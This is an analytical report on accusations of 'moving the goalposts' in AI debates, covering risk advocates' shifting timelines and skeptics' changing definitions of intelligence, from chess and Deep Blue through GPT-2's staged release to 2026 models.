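# Moving the goalposts in the AI debate: risk advocates, capability skeptics and the record since GPT-2

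## The two accusations and the people who make them

To move the goalposts in an argument is to change the conditions for winning after someone has met them. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often accuse one another of this. Some officials and writers say that those who warn of an AI catastrophe keep pushing back the date when nothing happens, then repeat the same warning. This report calls that the postponement charge. Others make what it calls the redefinition charge, that people who doubt AI's abilities say a task requires understanding, then deny that it ever did once a machine can do it.

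The postponement charge targets risk advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that policy should address the risk now. The redefinition charge targets capability skeptics, who argue that current AI lacks abilities such as understanding, reasoning, agency or general intelligence, or will not gain them soon. Much of the quarrel is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most mental work.

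### Language models and how people test them

Nearly all the disputed systems are language models, programs that predict the next fragment of a text from the text before it. Engineers train a model on an enormous quantity of writing, slightly adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) whenever it predicts badly. It can then write by predicting a fragment, adding it to the text and predicting again. Further training on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers turns it into something like ChatGPT. Its abilities, such as using French grammar, come from training and are not programmed in, which is why informed people can look at the same output and disagree over whether the model has learned about the world or only about how text usually goes.

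Scaling means building models with more parameters and training them on more text with more computation. By 2020, researchers had found that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve as these quantities grow. The curve does not measure reasoning or judgment, and much of the argument since GPT-2 has been about whether these improve along with prediction and for how long.

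A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known capability skeptics, distrusts benchmarks because models can exploit accidental patterns in the questions and because companies do not disclose their training text, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model had already seen the answers. A skeptic accused of redefinition for dismissing a passed test may therefore be making an excuse, or may have noticed that the test was bad.

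Reasoning models came later. Developers train them to write out long intermediate steps before answering, typically by giving them problems with checkable solutions and reinforcing the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024. By December the full version was out, and Newcomer's *Has AI Hit a Wall?* (2024) named mathematics and coding as the areas likely to improve most. Many of the skeptics' most-quoted remarks predate these models, so it matters which model a remark was about.

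The table lists the systems covered in the record. For the 2026 entries, OpenAI described the rating of its newest model in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, ranked Anthropic's model first on its September 2026 page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Business Today described Google's model in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026).

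| System | Date | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February to November 2019, in stages | Wrote several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Mid-2020 | Over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2; could take up a new task from a few examples in the prompt |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Accepted images as well as text; much more dependable on exam questions and code |
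| o1 (OpenAI) | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full) | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Longer reasoning, with web search and running code as part of it |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | One product that chose between a quick answer and long reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | First model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cyber capability |
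| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Took first place on Artificial Analysis's combined index |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Announced 30 September 2026 | Aimed at longer work tasks; restricted access at first |

### The postponement charge

The technology columnist Kevin Roose gave the charge its familiar wording in December 2024, when he described a "crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He was moderating a panel that became the New York Times podcast episode *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). He said people were starting to discount the predictions because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". On the same panel, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world too.

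Roose's remark is milder than its reputation. He described an audience losing patience and named nobody who had predicted that a particular system would cause a catastrophe. A warning about future systems can also be right even if current ones are harmless. He identified a real loss of credibility, but not a false prediction.

David Sacks went further on 9 August 2025, two days after the launch of GPT-5, when he declared on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" ("doomer" is the usual unfriendly word for a risk advocate). Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) identifies him as White House special adviser for AI and crypto at the time, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the full post. Sacks attributed to the doomers a theory of "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence.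 He countered that the leading models performed similarly and that companies kept leapfrogging one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off. He also said that models were specializing, some in coding and some in mathematics, whereas under the theory one model would know everything. He added that models still could not set their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check their work, so forecasts of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI itself.

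Sacks's argument is much better than the observation that the world is still here, because he named something that could not happen if the theory were true and said that it was happening. But he quoted no one who held the theory, and rapid take-off is only one of the routes to disaster that risk advocates describe. The absence of a take-off by August 2025 also doesn't show that none will come later. Sacks half conceded this when he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan was less careful and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". The blogger, who was pleased with GPT-5, sided with Sacks and thought the release was evidence against the extreme utopian scenarios as well as the destructive ones.

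Krishnan's words appear in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an excerpt in the newsletter Obsolete from a *MIT Technology Review* feature. The reporter interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier, but they had not changed their minds about the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI within even the next 30 years would be reason enough to have many people working on the problem.

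Critics accuse risk advocates of changing their predicted dates but not their conclusion. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post addressed to effective altruists (a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk), notes that the expected arrival of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. "The can is kicked," it says. The post accepts a single adjustment of this kind but objects to repeated ones made without going back to first principles. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* goes further and accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the risk advocates' case bluntly, of using unfalsifiable theories to cover a lack of evidence.

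Together these make a serious charge. If risk advocates read every release without a disaster as "not yet", and every later date as "more time to prepare", then nothing that could happen before the catastrophe would count against their forecast of it. Toner answers that if a danger thirty years away would justify the work, a shift from five years to eight changes little. But only people whose case never rested on the shorter date can give that answer, which rules out anyone who demanded emergency measures because AGI was two years away.

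The political scientist John Mueller (2026) makes an older and looser version of the charge in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, which sets the AI warnings of September 2026 beside earlier forecasts of the end, including Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a third world war. The list fairly shows that eminent people can be confidently wrong about the end of civilization. It has no bearing on whether any particular risk advocate has changed a criterion, meaning a condition stated in advance that would show their claim true or false.

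### The redefinition charge

In 2023 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind who helped coin the term AGI, wrote on X that AGI was probably not far off. By AGI he meant better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He added that some people now wanted to "set the AGI bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", and took this as a sign of how much progress there had been. His remark describes what historians of the field call the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

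Legg's complaint is appealing because a test of general intelligence that most people would fail is measuring something else. But Marcus quoted the post and made the same accusation in return. He wrote that eighteen months earlier he had proposed a definition requiring resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence or beyond it, and that nobody had objected. Settling now for beating the average untrained person, he argued, was like lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. "Whose goal post changed? Not mine." He wanted the higher bar because people expect machines to work. Humans are bad at long multiplication, and nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average human.

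The best-known charge of redefinition drew the same charge in return, and Legg and Marcus could each point to a definition. Legg was comparing a machine with a person, while Marcus was asking whether the machine could be relied on for the job. Either standard is defensible if the person using it states it early and keeps to it.

The fullest recent case against a skeptic comes from the essayist Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published in autumn 2026. Pinker, a psychologist, had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and its knowledge can come only from observation and experiment. Alexander writes that Pinker doubted further gains around GPT-2 in 2019, again in a 2022 debate, and again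 in 2023, when Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". A better model followed each time. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, including the present level or just short of human ability.

The list of dates is a strong record of failed expectations, though Pinker's critic chose which of his statements to include, and doubting exponential improvement is not the same as denying improvement. It is weaker evidence of moved goalposts, because Pinker's main claim, that intelligence is many things and not one, seems to have stayed the same. Alexander has to answer that claim on its merits, and he does, citing research in which a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores across very different tests. If that finding holds up, it damages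 Pinker's position much more than the list of dates does.

Some people accept the redefinition charge but still make a version of the postponement charge. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania grants that there is a long record of wrong forecasts about what AI would never do. He says the people who predicted rapid improvement were right, which makes it more puzzling that the growth, the job losses and the upheaval in daily life have not appeared, and he asks how much longer everyone has to wait.

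### Camps that do not line up

Only some people fit a simple division between risk advocates, who believe in AI and want it regulated, and skeptics, who do neither. One who does is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable" in September 2026, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal traces the risk advocates' camp to Yudkowsky, who had started out among the optimists.

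Sacks and Krishnan fit the pattern as skeptics, since they doubted that AGI was near and opposed heavy regulation. But people who believe in powerful AI don't necessarily favor caution. At Donald Trump's announcement of the Stargate data-center project in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and promised a golden age. Obsolete describes a camp of accelerationists who fear that AI is moving too slowly and that regulation will stifle it.

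The writers usually called AI ethicists tend to think that the industry overstates the pace of progress, but they still favor regulation, for harms that are already here. Two prominent doubters, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that AGI is a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect investment and public money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the industry's boosters and those who fear extinction as supporting the same picture, in which AI has supreme capabilities. From this position, both accusations look like part of a dispute between people who share that picture. Prospect reports Bender's complaint that journalists ignore critics like her or put them in a "sceptics box".

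Some supporters of the crying-wolf charge want less AI. Pull The Plug, a British campaign against AI's harms, published Ioan Marc Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* in October 2026. Jones argues that executives raise alarms to advertise the power of their products, that none of the alarms has come true, and that the talk of extinction draws attention away from everyday harms such as copyright theft. He reaches nearly the same conclusion as Sacks, but his politics are the opposite.

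The word "doomer" covers people who disagree with one another. One commenter on the post *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* objected to the idea of a single doomer movement. The objection is reasonable and applies to skeptics too, since Marcus is no more responsible for Pinker's forecasts than Toner is for Yudkowsky's.

### Telling legislators whom to ignore

Disputes about who changed a definition normally stay among academics, but this one has reached governments because both accusations are used as reasons to disregard a witness.

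In November 2025, while working in the White House, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of wealthy donors that he said had manufactured it (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with giving up the race for AI dominance (Fortune, 2026). By June 2026 Fortune was calling him the former AI czar. The venture capitalists Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen make a related case in *Replay 2025*, a conversation with Sacks (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026). They defend "permissionless innovation" and argue that America's advantage depends on enabling builders. Risk advocates quoted by Obsolete worry that they could lose the European Union's AI Act and California's new AI safety law, SB 53, because of disappointment with one product, GPT-5.

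*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, made the same move against skeptics earlier. It compared doubters of AI risk with climate deniers, whose influence had delayed government action, and urged people to call out "AI risk denialism" wherever they found it. The comparison is weak because the consensus that Yampolskiy accuses skeptics of defying is that of the AI safety community, which people join largely because they are already worried. He also concedes that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, since the evidence is thinner and no one can yet test such a system.

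Yampolskiy also argues that people whose salaries and stock options depend on AI will not admit that it is unsafe. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* attributes the opposite behavior partly to money, arguing that executives told Congress and the public that their technology might destroy the world in part because the warning made the technology sound impressive. Since a financial motive explains denial and alarm equally well, it doesn't help a legislator choose between them.

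## When changing a criterion is fair and when it is not

A legislator can check what a person wrote, when they wrote it and what happened next, but cannot see their motives. The definition of moving the goalposts must be strict enough to clear people who changed their minds honestly. It means replacing a criterion after the result is in, without a reason that would have been good beforehand, in a way that preserves the conclusion. The charge fails if any part of that is missing. A critic is not moving the goalposts if they change the test before anyone has taken it, or change it afterwards but give up the conclusion.

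A reader can apply the definition to a dated record by asking five questions. The questions are this report's synthesis, not an established standard.

1. Did the person or body state a criterion in advance?
2. Did the same person or body change it?
3. Was the result in by then?
4. Did they admit the change and justify it?
5. Did their conclusion, or their confidence in it, move?

Suppose a columnist writes in January that computer programs do not understand fiction. She promises to change her mind when one scores 80% on a teacher's exam about a newly published novel. In June a program scores 86%. In July she writes that programs still do not understand fiction, because understanding a novel means being moved by it.

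The columnist moved the goalpost. She set a task and a pass mark in advance, then changed the criterion herself a month after the result came in. If a rival columnist had written the July piece, that would only be a disagreement between two people about fiction. She did not mention the exam or explain why being moved mattered in July when it had not mattered in January, yet she reached the same conclusion and was just as sure of it.

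Now suppose the teacher had copied the questions from a study guide in the program's training text. That would have been a good reason to reject the exam in January too. If the columnist points it out in July and asks for a fresh exam with the same pass mark, she is being fair, even though she is objecting after seeing the result and her conclusion has not changed. Most real disputes are about whether the reason someone offers is more like the leaked exam or the remark about being moved.

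In practice, critics seldom say what a system would have to do to prove them wrong. A critic who never stated a criterion cannot have moved it, but may still be fairly criticized for making a claim that no result could have counted against.

### Updates, better tests, Scotsmen and patches

Updating on evidence is the most defensible practice that people mistake for moving the goalposts. In 1996, after world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that machines would need many more years to challenge the best humans. An improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) acknowledged his forecast and counted himself among the many people the match had proved wrong. A forecaster who postpones his date for AGI because progress has disappointed him is also updating on evidence,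 provided that he revises any conclusions he based on the earlier date.

Replacing a poor measure is harder to judge, because the replacement often comes just after a machine has done well. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) raises the suspicion that people revise their definition of intelligence to exclude the best machine, then offers the alternative that new tests reflect a better understanding of intelligence. Either could be true of a given revision. A revision is easier to defend if the person making it can explain what the old test missed, and easier still if they said so before a machine did well on it.

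John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", raised his objection to computer chess early. His Soviet colleague Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists experiment on. McCarthy (1989) complained in a draft that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become more of a sport and a business. He noted that a machine called Deep Thought had just beaten its first grandmaster, using millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster did. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* (2010) quotes his later version of the complaint, in which geneticists hold fruit-fly races and breed flies to win them. Anyone who agreed with McCarthy in 1989 could dismiss Deep Blue's win eight years later without changing their criterion.

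The philosopher Antony Flew named the "no true Scotsman" move, in which a speaker redefines a word to protect a claim from a counterexample. A man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge and, when told of one who does, replies that no *true* Scotsman does. In the AI version, someone says that no computer can reason and, when one solves a reasoning problem, says that it was not real reasoning. This differs from moving a goalpost because the man never offered a test that anyone could pass. Qualifiers such as "real", "true" and "genuine" are legitimate if the speaker has said what they exclude, but suspicious if the speaker adds them only after hearing a counterexample.

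The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos studied research programmes, in which scientists protect a central theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if each adjustment only explains away the latest failure. The Substack writer gus1365199 illustrates the difference with astronomy in *Summits and Goalposts*. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' paths to fit what they had seen, and learned nothing new from them. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory required, astronomers assumed there was an unseen planet and calculated where it had to be. Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune.

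Both groups rescued a theory after a bad result, but the Newtonians' prediction could have failed, because they might have found an empty patch of sky. gus1365199 uses this distinction to defend François Chollet's ARC puzzles, whose designers have issued a harder version each time models caught up. Each new version commits the designers in advance to a claim about what machines should find hard, whereas a bad critic only issues more denials.

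That is a good defense of replacing a test, though it does not show that Chollet is right about intelligence. Lakatos's standard also covers a problem that the five questions may not cover. A person could admit every change and give a respectable reason for each, yet go ten years without making a prediction that came true. The complaint that risk advocates keep "kicking the can" is of this kind, and supporting it requires a series of statements by the same people.

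### Chess before and after Deep Blue

The computer scientist Larry Tesler described the AI effect around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but his *CV* gives the words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation turns his remark into a joke about a field that loses credit for its successes. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, and who must therefore deny that anything a machine or an animal can do is intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck is usually credited with a longer version, which Daring Fireball (2016) reprinted. In that version, a chorus of critics said "That's not thinking" every time somebody made a computer play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem.

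Alan Turing anticipated the AI effect. He wrote that one man might consider an object intelligent and another not, because "the second man would have found out the rules of its behaviour". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes the remark and contrasts the AI effect with the ELIZA effect, in which people imagine intelligence in a simple program. Turing noticed the ELIZA effect too, and said that playing chess against a machine feels like matching wits with something alive. Kasparov felt much the same on 10 February 1996, when Deep Blue offered him a pawn in the first game of their match. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called it a wonderful and extremely human move.

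Douglas Hofstadter is the best test case for the AI effect, because *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) contains both Tesler's sentence and a guess about chess. Hofstadter speculated that any programs able to beat everyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won one game against Kasparov but lost the match, he told a New York Times reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. The Spokesman-Review ran the report as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

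In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter stated something close to a criterion when he guessed that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. Seventeen years later, when Deep Blue was about to prove him wrong, he openly admitted his mistake and stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. Although it looks bad that he lowered his opinion of chess without raising his opinion of machines, and did so when the result was nearly in, he was plainly right. The alternative was to call a machine that knew nothing but chess generally intelligent. His picture of general intelligence, a program that could get bored and change the subject, had not changed since 1979.

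He also told the reporter that music and literature require a soul, and that he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer created them at an artistic level. He named this new criterion before any machine had met it, so later readers can hold him to it.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, defended Hofstadter less well between the two matches. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he concedes that events had "thoroughly disproved" the guess, but argues that in a deeper sense the 1996 match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right". Davis says Kasparov won because he could step outside the game, see where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it. He adds that even if a later program overcame this advantage, the essential point about abstract reasoning would remain. Davis therefore counts Kasparov's win as support for the point but would not count a loss against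 it. The point may well be true, but the match was then no evidence for it.

People who believed in thinking machines also made some adjustments. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade. He expected a program that imitated a grandmaster's selective search, and he helped to design one. In 1996 he admitted that he had not foreseen the role of brute-force calculation. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it also discarded useless moves and so was somewhat selective. His forecast was wrong about both the date and the method, but he kept his conclusion that machines think, as Hofstadter kept the opposite one, and both men were open about it.

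Two other professors had no goalpost to move, because their views did not depend on what machines could do. The philosopher John Searle, who had long argued against the possibility of mechanical thought, told the same reporter that chess is mathematically trivial, because every position has an optimal move, and that human intelligence requires consciousness. *How Hard Is Chess*, written by the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter while the 1997 match was still tied, goes further. It allows that computers may one day be better than humans at nearly everything, but insists that they will still have no minds. The AI effect is a poor description of such views, since no feat of Deep Blue's could have changed them, and a machine's failures cannot support them either.

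### What readers of AI news mark up

The chess quotations come from a few professors. In work published in 2023, the Stanford psychologists Santoro and Monin tested whether ordinary people shift their standards when they hear of AI's progress. They had noticed that when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go, people talking about it seemed defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do.

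*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes the study, in which researchers listed 20 human traits. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, such as using language, using logic, remembering things and recognizing faces, and ten as distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. To check this, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. These people rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential each trait is to being human.

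Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Further experiments tested whether participants were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and whether any humanlike thing would have had the same effect. Just telling people that AI was improving produced the same result. Nearly 5,000 people took part in the four experiments, which were all run before ChatGPT's release.

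The researchers had also predicted that people would rate the shared traits as less essential, but readers of the AI article thought logic and language just as essential to being human as readers of the tree article did. That doesn't fit well with Tesler's sentence, which implies that logic should have dropped off the list as machines got good at it. The experiments were also about what makes someone human rather than what makes something intelligent, and they compared groups of readers instead of following any one person's stated criterion. They show a motive that could lead people to adopt a new standard, but not that Hofstadter or anyone else did so.

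The reaction also depends on the machine's abilities. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports a separate set of experiments in which people who met machines with social and emotional skills attributed a humanlike mind to them. They then judged actual people to be less human, which led them to treat people worse. When the machines had abilities that no human could have, participants judged people to be more human.

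### Old claims and new claims from different people

Much of the evidence for moved goalposts pairs an old claim from one person with a new claim from another, a mistake this reference calls the camp error. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* could lead a careless reader to make it. The article reports that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said in a 1992 book that formidable chess machines would forever remain science fiction. It then turns to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who thinks the true test is the ability to create, for instance by writing fiction. A careless reader could conclude that a single skeptic was wrong about chess and then changed the test to writing fiction. If the summary is fair to Dreyfus, he did make a bad prediction about chess, but it was Bringsjord who proposed the test of creativity.

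The February 1996 report could be misused in the same way. It includes Simon's forecast, Searle's contempt for chess and Hofstadter's change of mind. A writer who calls all three "the experts" can claim that the experts first said chess would show thinking and then said it shows nothing, even though only Hofstadter changed his view of what chess requires.

The popular version of the redefinition charge accuses everyone. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), Deni Ellis Béchard writes that "we" have continually moved the target. A friend of his had argued that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence. The friend may be right, but people in 1995 had not committed to a definition, and many who are now unimpressed were children then or had no opinion. A society can change how it uses a word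 without anyone acting unfairly.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, better explains why the experts seem inconsistent. He compares the researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI, Geoffrey Hinton, who says that language models understand language as people do, and Yann LeCun, who says that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat. Each has a different facet of intelligence in mind, such as breadth of performance or the ability to plan. Nguyen suggests that giving each facet its own word would make debates easier to untangle. He also doubts that notions of intelligence form the core of a single research programme in Lakatos's sense. If he is right, one can accuse a particular person of running a degenerating programme, but not "the skeptics" as a group, because they do not share a programme.

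The same caution applies to risk advocates. A crowd forecast of when AGI will arrive can move by three years because its members changed their minds, or only because different people answered.

### Goalposts that move closer

Criteria can also become easier for machines to meet, though critics of skeptics tend to describe them becoming harder. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, by the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche (2017), argues that the AI successes of the time owed something to a looser measure of success, which younger researchers hardly noticed. Early researchers on machine translation measured how far their systems fell short of human translators, since a wrong word could cause a political crisis. By 2017 the main use was reading foreign web pages, where even a rough translation is welcome, and people in effect measured how far a system had risen above zero. A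 system could therefore count as a success while failing the tests that the early researchers had set.

Darwiche thought this change was mostly healthy because it produced useful products, but he objected to people describing those products as human-level. Some of his own doubts have not held up. In 2017 he asked whether these systems could pass a science test at the level of a competent middle schooler, and by 2025 Béchard was writing about models that solve PhD-level questions.

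Self-driving cars are a less fair case. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that within a year Tesla would have over a million cars with full self-driving. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, writes that this and similar predictions for 2020 failed "despite attempts to redefine 'full self-driving' into existence". If a company sells a feature under that name while the driver still has to watch the road, it has not kept the promise.

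The definition of AGI can be loosened in the same way. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, and a company that announced AGI because its system chats well would be lowering that standard. Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any such announcement by OpenAI. Helen Toner has observed that today's best systems surpass some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. An executive could therefore announce AGI without changing any definition, by picking the easiest existing one, which would repeat the camp error.

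### One standard for people and machines

Hofstadter and McDermott both compared Deep Blue to an aircraft, Hofstadter to explain why it was not thinking and McDermott to argue that it was. In McDermott's view, denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess makes as little sense as denying that an airplane flies on the grounds that its wings stay still. He did not consider the machine intelligent in general, since it could win at chess but not recognize a chess piece. He objected to commentators who denied it any intelligence because it searched millions of moves "blindly".

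People tell him that grandmasters do not search 200 million sequences a second. When he asks how they know, they answer that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but he points out that people are unaware of most of what goes on in their minds. Suppose, he says, that a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position with 10,000 others the grandmaster has studied. We call the grandmaster insightful because the right position just comes to mind, but if a computer did the same, its laborious checking would be visible and we would call it blind. He argues that any successful explanation of intelligence must break it down into small steps that are not intelligent, so dismissing a computer because it takes only blind steps would rule out brains as well.

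Others have since developed this into a general case against double standards. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that a machine may have an ability and still fail a test of it because something else limits its performance. Psychologists already make this allowance for children and animals. Firestone wanted comparisons that put similar constraints on humans and machines. The philosopher Cameron Buckner added that critics often compare machines with an idealized person who makes none of the mistakes real people make. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two biases in how people test language models. Testers overlook incidental obstacles that keep a model from showing what it can do, and they refuse to count a successful strategy as competence because humans would use a different one.

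The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell has a reply that also starts from McDermott. In 1976 he mocked AI researchers for giving part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND" and then believing the name. Mitchell says the field does the same with its benchmarks, and she lists a question-answering dataset, a reading-comprehension dataset and a "General Language Understanding Evaluation". By 2021 the best machines had beaten the human scores on all three, which usually came from online crowd workers. Headlines then announced that computers were better than humans at reading. In her view, the tests covered very limited versions of these skills, and many of them let a machine do well by relying on accidental patterns, which is also Marcus's complaint about benchmarks.

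Mitchell and the philosophers can both be right, because they are warning against different mistakes. A human exam works because its designers know roughly how people come to pass it. A person who answers questions about a passage correctly has nearly always read and understood it, so the examiner doesn't need to check. She does need to check a machine, but she has to apply the same standard to people. Objecting that Deep Blue "searches blindly" fails that standard, for the reasons McDermott gave. Objecting that it was narrow is fair, because Davis pointed out that it could not answer "What is checkmate?", and a human champion who couldn't would puzzle us just as much.

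In Nguyen's examples, AI systems have solved research-level mathematics problems and also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Mathematics exams for humans do not test for this combination because no person has it. An examiner can fairly add simple questions like the decimal comparison for a machine, even if she would not ask a student the same questions, as long as she adds them before she sees the score.

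## Warnings of danger from GPT-2 to GPT-4

The charge that risk advocates keep postponing the danger assumes that they predicted harm from particular systems and that the harm never came. Checking this requires distinguishing between predictions of harm, statements that harm is possible, precautions and calls for regulation, which sound alike in a headline.

Suppose an engineer inspects an old bridge. She might predict that it will collapse by spring, or say only that it could collapse under a heavy lorry. She might also close it to lorries while she runs more tests, or ask for a law requiring inspections of every old bridge. If the bridge is still standing in summer, only the prediction has been proved wrong. Whether the closure was a waste depends on how likely a collapse seemed at the time and how much disruption it caused. The claim that the bridge could collapse may still be true, but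 if the bridge reopens and heavy lorries cross it every day for five years, she should think a collapse much less likely than she did.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has parodied critics who miss the difference. In his parody, someone proposes that a boy watch the sheep and shout if a wolf comes, and a critic who sees no wolves tells them to stop crying wolf. But people who issue warnings can exploit the difference by saying "could" in a tone that implies "soon" and, when nothing happens, pointing out that they only said "could".

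### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed malicious uses that the company could "imagine": writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, and mass-producing abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore published only a small version, with 8% as many parameters, and called this an experiment. It admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said the delay would limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

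OpenAI said that GPT-2 might cause harm and took a precaution. It also asked governments to consider monitoring the effects of AI and measuring its progress. It did not say that GPT-2 would cause any particular harm by any particular date. Its closest statement to a prediction was that the public would need to become more skeptical of text online.

OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it released a version with 355 million parameters and said it would now publish larger models one at a time and study the effects of each, a policy it called staged release. MIT Technology Review was right to describe this as a revision of OpenAI's stance, since the February announcement had not promised further stages. OpenAI made the change openly, before it had much evidence about misuse either way.

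A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its partners at Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, had asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of GPT-2's better articles, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. OpenAI said the results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It still planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or malicious use of the August version changed its mind.

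The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported that day. By then the Cornell team had given the May model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the August model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another partner, a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, had further trained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology, which showed that the misuse OpenAI had imagined was possible.

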